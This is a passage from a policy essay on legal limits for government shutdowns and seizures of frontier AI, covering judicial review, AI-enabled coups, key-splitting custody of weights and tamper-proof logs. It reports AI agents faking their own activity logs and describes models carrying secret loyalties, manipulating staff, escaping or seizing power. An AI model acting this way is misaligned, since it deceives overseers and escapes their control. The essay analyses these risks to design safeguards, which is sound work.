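An attack on a power grid by AI agents would probably exceed that ratio easily. But if a company plans to release a model next week, waiting half a day does almost no harm. A law could therefore require officials to get a judge's permission before blocking a release, and let them stop an attack at once if they go to a judge within three days. The June order probably should have required permission first. By the government's account, officials had time to ask Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable before they acted, so they also had time to call a judge.

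Ordinary court procedure offers a precedent for fast review. A federal judge who issues a restraining order without hearing the other side must normally limit it to 14 days, with one extension. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary 45 days, which looks long by comparison.

The judge should be able to narrow an order as well as cancel it, for example by exempting hospitals. The law should also make the order lapse if the government misses the deadline for producing its evidence. If the judge needs more time, the order should probably continue for a few days, so that a dangerous model isn't restarted just because the court is busy.

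Damages awarded afterward are the weakest check, though they do not slow a response. The official who made the mistake seldom pays them personally, and survivors of the Japanese American internment waited more than four decades for compensation. Damages are still needed for losses that even a three-day review cannot prevent.

### Secret evidence and expert advice

A fast hearing is of little use if the judge sees only the government's evidence. The American court that approves intelligence wiretaps usually hears only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it approved almost 34,000 applications and rejected 11, though its judges sent others back for changes. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, who had no lawyer there to point them out.

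Britain lets *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance, challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who cannot see it. But they usually cannot discuss the evidence with that person once they have read it. This would be a serious handicap in a case about AI, because the AI company's engineers are often the only people who could explain why a test result is misleading.

There is less reason to hide technical evidence from an AI company than an informer's name from a terrorism suspect. The company already knows its own model, and it can't fix a safeguard without knowing how someone bypassed it. Anthropic rebutted much of the case against Fable only by running other models on the material in Amazon's report. A shutdown law could let engineers with security clearances see the technical evidence, with intelligence sources removed, unless officials suspect the company's own staff of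 causing the danger.

Judges would still depend on experts. The government's technical staff work for the administration that issued the order, and many outside specialists work for the company or its rivals. The courts could choose a panel of experts before any crisis, check their financial interests and arrange security clearances. Two panel members could then advise the judge and state in writing where they disagreed.

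A judge can also look for inconsistencies, as the Belmarsh judges did. In June, before considering anything more technical, a court could have asked officials why they had restricted Fable but not other models with similar abilities.

### Can law restrain a government in a crisis?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legislators and judges act too slowly and know too little to control a modern executive in a crisis, so they usually defer to it. In their view, the real constraints are elections, public opinion and the president's need to be trusted.

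An older version of the argument comes from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party. Ferejohn (2012) writes that Schmitt seems to have concluded from the success of Germany's emergency decrees against hyperinflation that power will and should flow to the executive when parliament is deadlocked.

*Korematsu* and the House's attempt to redefine a calendar day both support Posner and Vermeule's view. But Truman gave back the steel mills during a war. After the Belmarsh ruling, ministers at first signalled that they would probably renew the detention law, as Dyer, White and Travis reported in *Judges' verdict on terror laws provokes constitutional crisis*. The judges could not strike the law down, yet in March 2005 Parliament replaced it with restrictions such as curfews and electronic tags.

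Posner and Vermeule could answer that these governments obeyed because defying a court would have lost them public support. That may be true, but it would mean that court rulings help politics restrain governments. Politics alone did little to protect Japanese Americans or foreign terrorism suspects, who were unpopular and had few votes. A small developer or a large AI company's foreign users would need the courts more than the large company itself, which has customers and lobbyists to defend it.

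Oren Gross, another law professor, accepts that officials may sometimes have to break the law. His article *Chaos and Rules* (2003) proposes that they do so openly, then face legal liability unless the public approves what they did. This would avoid stretching a statute and setting a bad precedent. In his *Korematsu* dissent, Justice Robert Jackson feared such a precedent would lie around "like a loaded weapon". Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue might stir up panic so they can continue.

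The steel case suggests that the public might never approve or reject an emergency action. Truman told Congress about the seizure the next day and invited it to overrule him, but Congress neither approved nor cancelled it. After President Roosevelt authorised the removal of Japanese Americans, Congress backed him within weeks, out of the same fear that had led to the order. Public approval is a poor test if it comes during the panic or never comes, and it would be a worse one in an AI crisis because the public could not see much of the evidence.

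Gross's idea has one good use for AI. An official without the authority to order a shutdown could say so and ask the company to stop voluntarily. OpenAI stopped its own tests in July without being ordered to. If a company refused, its refusal would be public, and the legislature could then decide whether to create the power to order a shutdown.

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that governments can and should stay within the law even in an emergency. Tribe and Gudridge also reject setting the Constitution aside in times of danger. Dyzenhaus wants legislators to help by designing new institutions, such as tribunals that can examine secret evidence. He especially criticizes what he calls *grey holes*, procedures that look like legal protection but let the government do as it pleases. He considers them worse than having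 no law at all because they make arbitrary power look legitimate.

Belmarsh supports Dyzenhaus's argument, since Parliament had given judges a means to challenge ministers and the judges used it. It also shows how slow review can be, because most of the suspects had spent almost three years in prison by the time the judges ruled. *Korematsu* is an example of what he calls a grey hole, where legal checks exist but barely constrain the government. A shutdown law could create another grey hole if the only hearing took place inside the department that issued the order, or if a judge's ruling came after the model was back online.

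## When the emergency power is control of AI itself

Courts have no troops of their own, so they rely on officials to follow their rulings. If President Truman had tried to keep the steel mills after losing in the Supreme Court, he would have needed the officials running them to keep breaking the law. An expiry date on emergency powers also fails if people keep obeying the holder after it passes, as happened in Rome.

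A government that took control of advanced AI to end a crisis might need far fewer analysts to read intercepted messages, officials to write orders and, eventually, soldiers to carry them out, because models could do much of their work. Unlike a seized steel mill, a seized AI system might therefore help a president defy a court that ordered its return.

### Why governments need people to obey

In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, where opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

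Refusing an order can also alert the public. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned rather than comply, and his deputy refused too. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but public outcry pushed Nixon into accepting a new one.

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) explain that American officials sometimes resist unlawful orders because they may face prosecution under a later president, the law protects their jobs if they refuse to break it, and they have moral views of their own. The three scholars expect government AI systems to be optimised for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. Such systems would also keep secrets, whereas people inside the government exposed the abuse of prisoners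 at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

Automation could also make abuses easier to hide, even if staff are just as honest, because fewer people would witness them. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000. Suppose each person in an unlawful operation has one chance in 1,000 of exposing it. Someone would expose an operation of 2,000 people about 86% of the time (1 − 0.999^2000), but an operation of 20 people only about 2% of the time. The real chances would differ because colleagues influence each other.

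People are an unreliable check. Soldiers and officials carried out the internment of Japanese Americans with little resistance. An AI system trained to obey the law might refuse an illegal order more dependably than a frightened clerk would. O'Keefe has argued for such systems, but concedes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI will be good at finding them. A government that held a model's weights could also retrain it to stop refusing.

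### The argument of *AI-enabled coups*

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power without the broad cooperation that earlier coups needed. It identifies three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Someone inside a company or government could train a secret loyalty into a model. The model would behave normally in tests, and might pass the loyalty on if it helped to build its successors.
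- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

The plotters could then turn a partly automated army against the government, or use AI to develop weapons and build their own force. An elected leader could also use AI surveillance and propaganda to dismantle the checks on his power. An emergency takeover of AI would make the leader's task easier, because he would have obtained exclusive access lawfully and could cite the crisis as a reason for secrecy.

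The report's safeguards include training models to refuse to help with coups and checking them for secret loyalties. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Several institutions should have access to the most capable systems. Governments should avoid merging AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

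### How soon AI could replace human cooperation

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI has not yet transformed the American government, which adopts new software slowly. A model cannot guard a prison or arrest a judge without people or capable robots. AI also improves fastest on tasks whose results can be checked, and nobody can practise a coup thousands of times to find out what works. Chan and colleagues expect automation to reduce the human support needed to seize power, but only "in the longer run".

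Rozenshtein is less reassured, and argues that today's tools, or those of the next few years, are enough to concentrate power in the presidency. This seems too strong for the use of force but plausible for surveillance, since software can replace someone who watches video far more easily than a soldier at a roadblock. Surveillance, already among the emergency powers most likely to become permanent, may therefore also be the first to lose its human check. A crisis could also speed up adoption by giving officials a reason to skip the usual tests and purchasing rules.

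### Whether dispersed control is safer

Spreading powerful AI among many groups makes a coup harder, but more people could use it to make a virus, and competing developers might skip safety tests to stay ahead. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers the opposite arrangement, in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. She takes no position on whether it should, but points out that a single project could set one standard for when to pause, without worrying about a less careful American rival.

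Governments can avoid part of this trade-off by sharing access to a model without sharing copies of it. Courts, legislators and opposition parties could use the same system on guarded computers, with safeguards that prevent its use to design a virus. This would stop the executive from being the only branch with good AI advice, though it would not stop developers from racing each other.

Some people might accept a higher risk of a human coup to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A reply to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that the two risks are connected, because plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily have people supervise it at the same time. A *misaligned* system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could then take power for itself. If that is right, keeping people in important government jobs protects against both risks.

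### From stopping a model to operating it

A government can stop a model, supervise the company that makes it, or operate the model for its own purposes.

| Level | What the government gains | Who can still refuse | Why it might not end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model | No new ability of its own | The company's staff | Officials fear blame; rivals benefit |
| Supervise a company | Inside information and influence over research | The company's managers and staff | A permanent agency grows around the task |
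| Operate a model for the state | A workforce and abilities that others lack | The few engineers who run it | Agencies depend on it and could use it to resist giving it up |

Shutting down a model is the easiest measure to reverse, since the company and its customers want the model back. Supervision is harder to end because it gives officials something they will want to keep. The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos caused only a short shutdown but led to supervision with no fixed end. Anthropic's promises of earlier access and computing power remained in place after the order was lifted, as did the government's threat to reimpose the controls.

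A government can keep control of a company for years without taking ownership. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the American government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Officials presented this as temporary, but the government still controlled both companies 17 years later. For several of those years, the Treasury collected nearly all of their profits.

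A government operating an AI model could use the model to avoid giving it back, a danger that Fannie Mae never posed. Rozenshtein imagines an AI attack on power and water systems that ends within 48 hours, while the surveillance set up to fight it continues. He also says that a president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and decide what counts as an emergency. Officials could then cite the model's warnings to justify continuing to use it, and outsiders without a comparable model would struggle to challenge those warnings.

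A government may still have good reasons to use a powerful model. If AI agents were attacking hospitals, an equally capable system might be the best way to find and stop them. The company could run its model under contract, so that its engineers could refuse improper requests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might also try to use the Defense Production Act to claim the computers needed for frontier training. An emergency law should therefore limit what officials do with seized computers as well as seized models.

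### Separating the power to stop from the power to use

It should be easy to stop a dangerous model and hard to put one to work for the state. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government project does the first well. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt. A saboteur might abuse this system, but a needless pause of an hour would do little harm.

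Continuing would be harder because researchers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, to a civilian board of technical experts. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model inside the project, and whenever the model gained access to more systems or data. Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

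Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board in much the same way as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Three members of one party could still win a simple-majority vote by themselves, but not if decisions required four votes.

The board would judge only technical safety. It could stop the project from connecting a model to police databases if the model was unreliable, but not on the grounds that the president planned to use it to track his opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety and strategic use are hard to separate, and leaves concentration of power outside the paper's scope.

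She does want the project to prepare for an attempted coup by its own members, as well as for stolen weights and a foreign threat of war. She suggests that stopping the plotters might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against rogue engineers, but a president who led the coup would command the military.

A separate institution should therefore approve how the state uses a model. O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban AI from the government functions most open to abuse unless Congress passes a law approving a particular system. These functions might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and prosecutions. He bases the proposal on the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Gillibrand, 2026)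 would apply a similar rule to many autonomous weapons. Congress would have to name the weapon and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years.

Under O'Keefe's rule, seizing a model in an emergency would not by itself let a president use it on citizens. But Congress may be too divided to approve even sensible uses, and O'Keefe considers this objection reasonable. He wants to give Congress its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. That would help members understand a proposal but would not make them vote quickly. An emergency law could approve a few defensive tasks in advance, such as finding copies of an escaped model and repairing the flaws it exploited.

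### Custody of the weights and logs

These approvals offer little protection if one official can start the model alone. Engineers could encrypt the stored weights and split the key among five holders, such as the company, a court, the legislature's auditor, a technical agency and the executive. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that rebuilding it requires a set minimum number of holders.

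The right number of required approvals depends on how often the holders make mistakes. Suppose each holder independently approves 90% of proper requests and 20% of improper ones. If any three of the five can unlock the weights, about 99% of proper requests succeed, but so do about 6% of improper ones. Requiring four holders cuts those figures to about 92% and 0.7%. Requiring all five would block about 41% of proper requests, which is too many for an emergency. The protection disappears if the president can dismiss the holders and appoint loyal replacements.

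Dividing the key protects the weights only in storage. Once the model is running, whoever controls the computers may be able to copy it. The law should therefore also keep the computers under an independent custodian and let any one key holder order the model shut down.

Overseers also need to see what the model has been doing. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs in July 2026, so logs should go to separate machines that the model cannot alter. Gillibrand's bill would require logs for the military's riskiest uses of AI and 15 days' notice to Congress before the first use. The Pentagon could delay that notice until 48 hours after the first use in extraordinary circumstances, which would probably include most emergencies. Congress would receive a description of the system and its safeguards, but would not automatically receive the logs.

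O'Keefe and his co-authors ask whether government AI could update congressional committees in real time or report abuses to Congress by itself. Sending logs automatically to an opposition-led committee would be a simpler start. Legislators would then depend less on officials willing to risk prison to reveal abuses. The committee would need tight security, because the logs could also help foreign spies.

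### Keeping seized AI out of domestic politics

The Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security, the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, barred agencies from using AI to profile or track people based "solely" on their exercise of legal rights. An official could get around the word "solely" by adding a security reason for watching a protester. The executive branch could also change the framework at a meeting of senior officials, without a vote in Congress.

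Gillibrand's bill would put limits into law. One of its bans uses the word "solely", but the bill would also stop the Defense Department from using AI to map the associations of Americans in the United States or assign them threat scores. It makes exceptions for cyber defence and for specific threats to military personnel and facilities. The larger gap is that the bill covers only the Defense Department, while the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills would put Homeland Security or Commerce in charge of a shutdown.

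A law on seized AI could apply to every agency, list the permitted emergency tasks and forbid all others. It should specifically ban using the model for election campaigns or to monitor legislators, judges and journalists, and ban retraining it to remove its refusals. O'Keefe would punish officials who wilfully break his proposed rules and suppliers who wilfully help them. That would give a company's engineers a personal reason to refuse, which would restore some of the human check that automation removes.

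### When the company keeps the power

Limits on the government could leave a company with the decisive advantage. *AI-enabled coups* treats company leaders as possible plotters too, and Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to frontier AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and a company far enough ahead in AI might be able to pay its fines, outspend the government's lawyers or break into the regulator's computers.

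Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance shows why companies should have some freedom to refuse the government. A California judge ruled for the company in August 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion from military contracts in September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. A company can therefore refuse, but it can lose business by doing so.

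The same freedom would be dangerous if it let a company ignore a lawful order to stop. The law should let a company refuse to work for the state, but not let it keep a dangerous model running or turn inspectors away. This would protect the public from an abusive government without letting the company veto its own regulation.

If the company's leaders were the danger, officials might have to replace them. Regulators already do this with failing banks. They sometimes move the business into a temporary "bridge bank", which normally has to close within two years, though they can extend the deadline. A court could appoint an administrator to secure an AI company's computers and keep essential services running, with no authority to use the company's models for the government. The appointment should be much shorter than two years, and the administrator should answer to the court rather than a minister.

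The government would also need the skill to tell whether a company had really stopped. Its technical agency may need powerful models of its own to test the company's systems and check the results, which would give the state some of the capability these limits are meant to contain. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the agency separate from the police, the military and the intelligence services, and allowing it to use the models only for testing.
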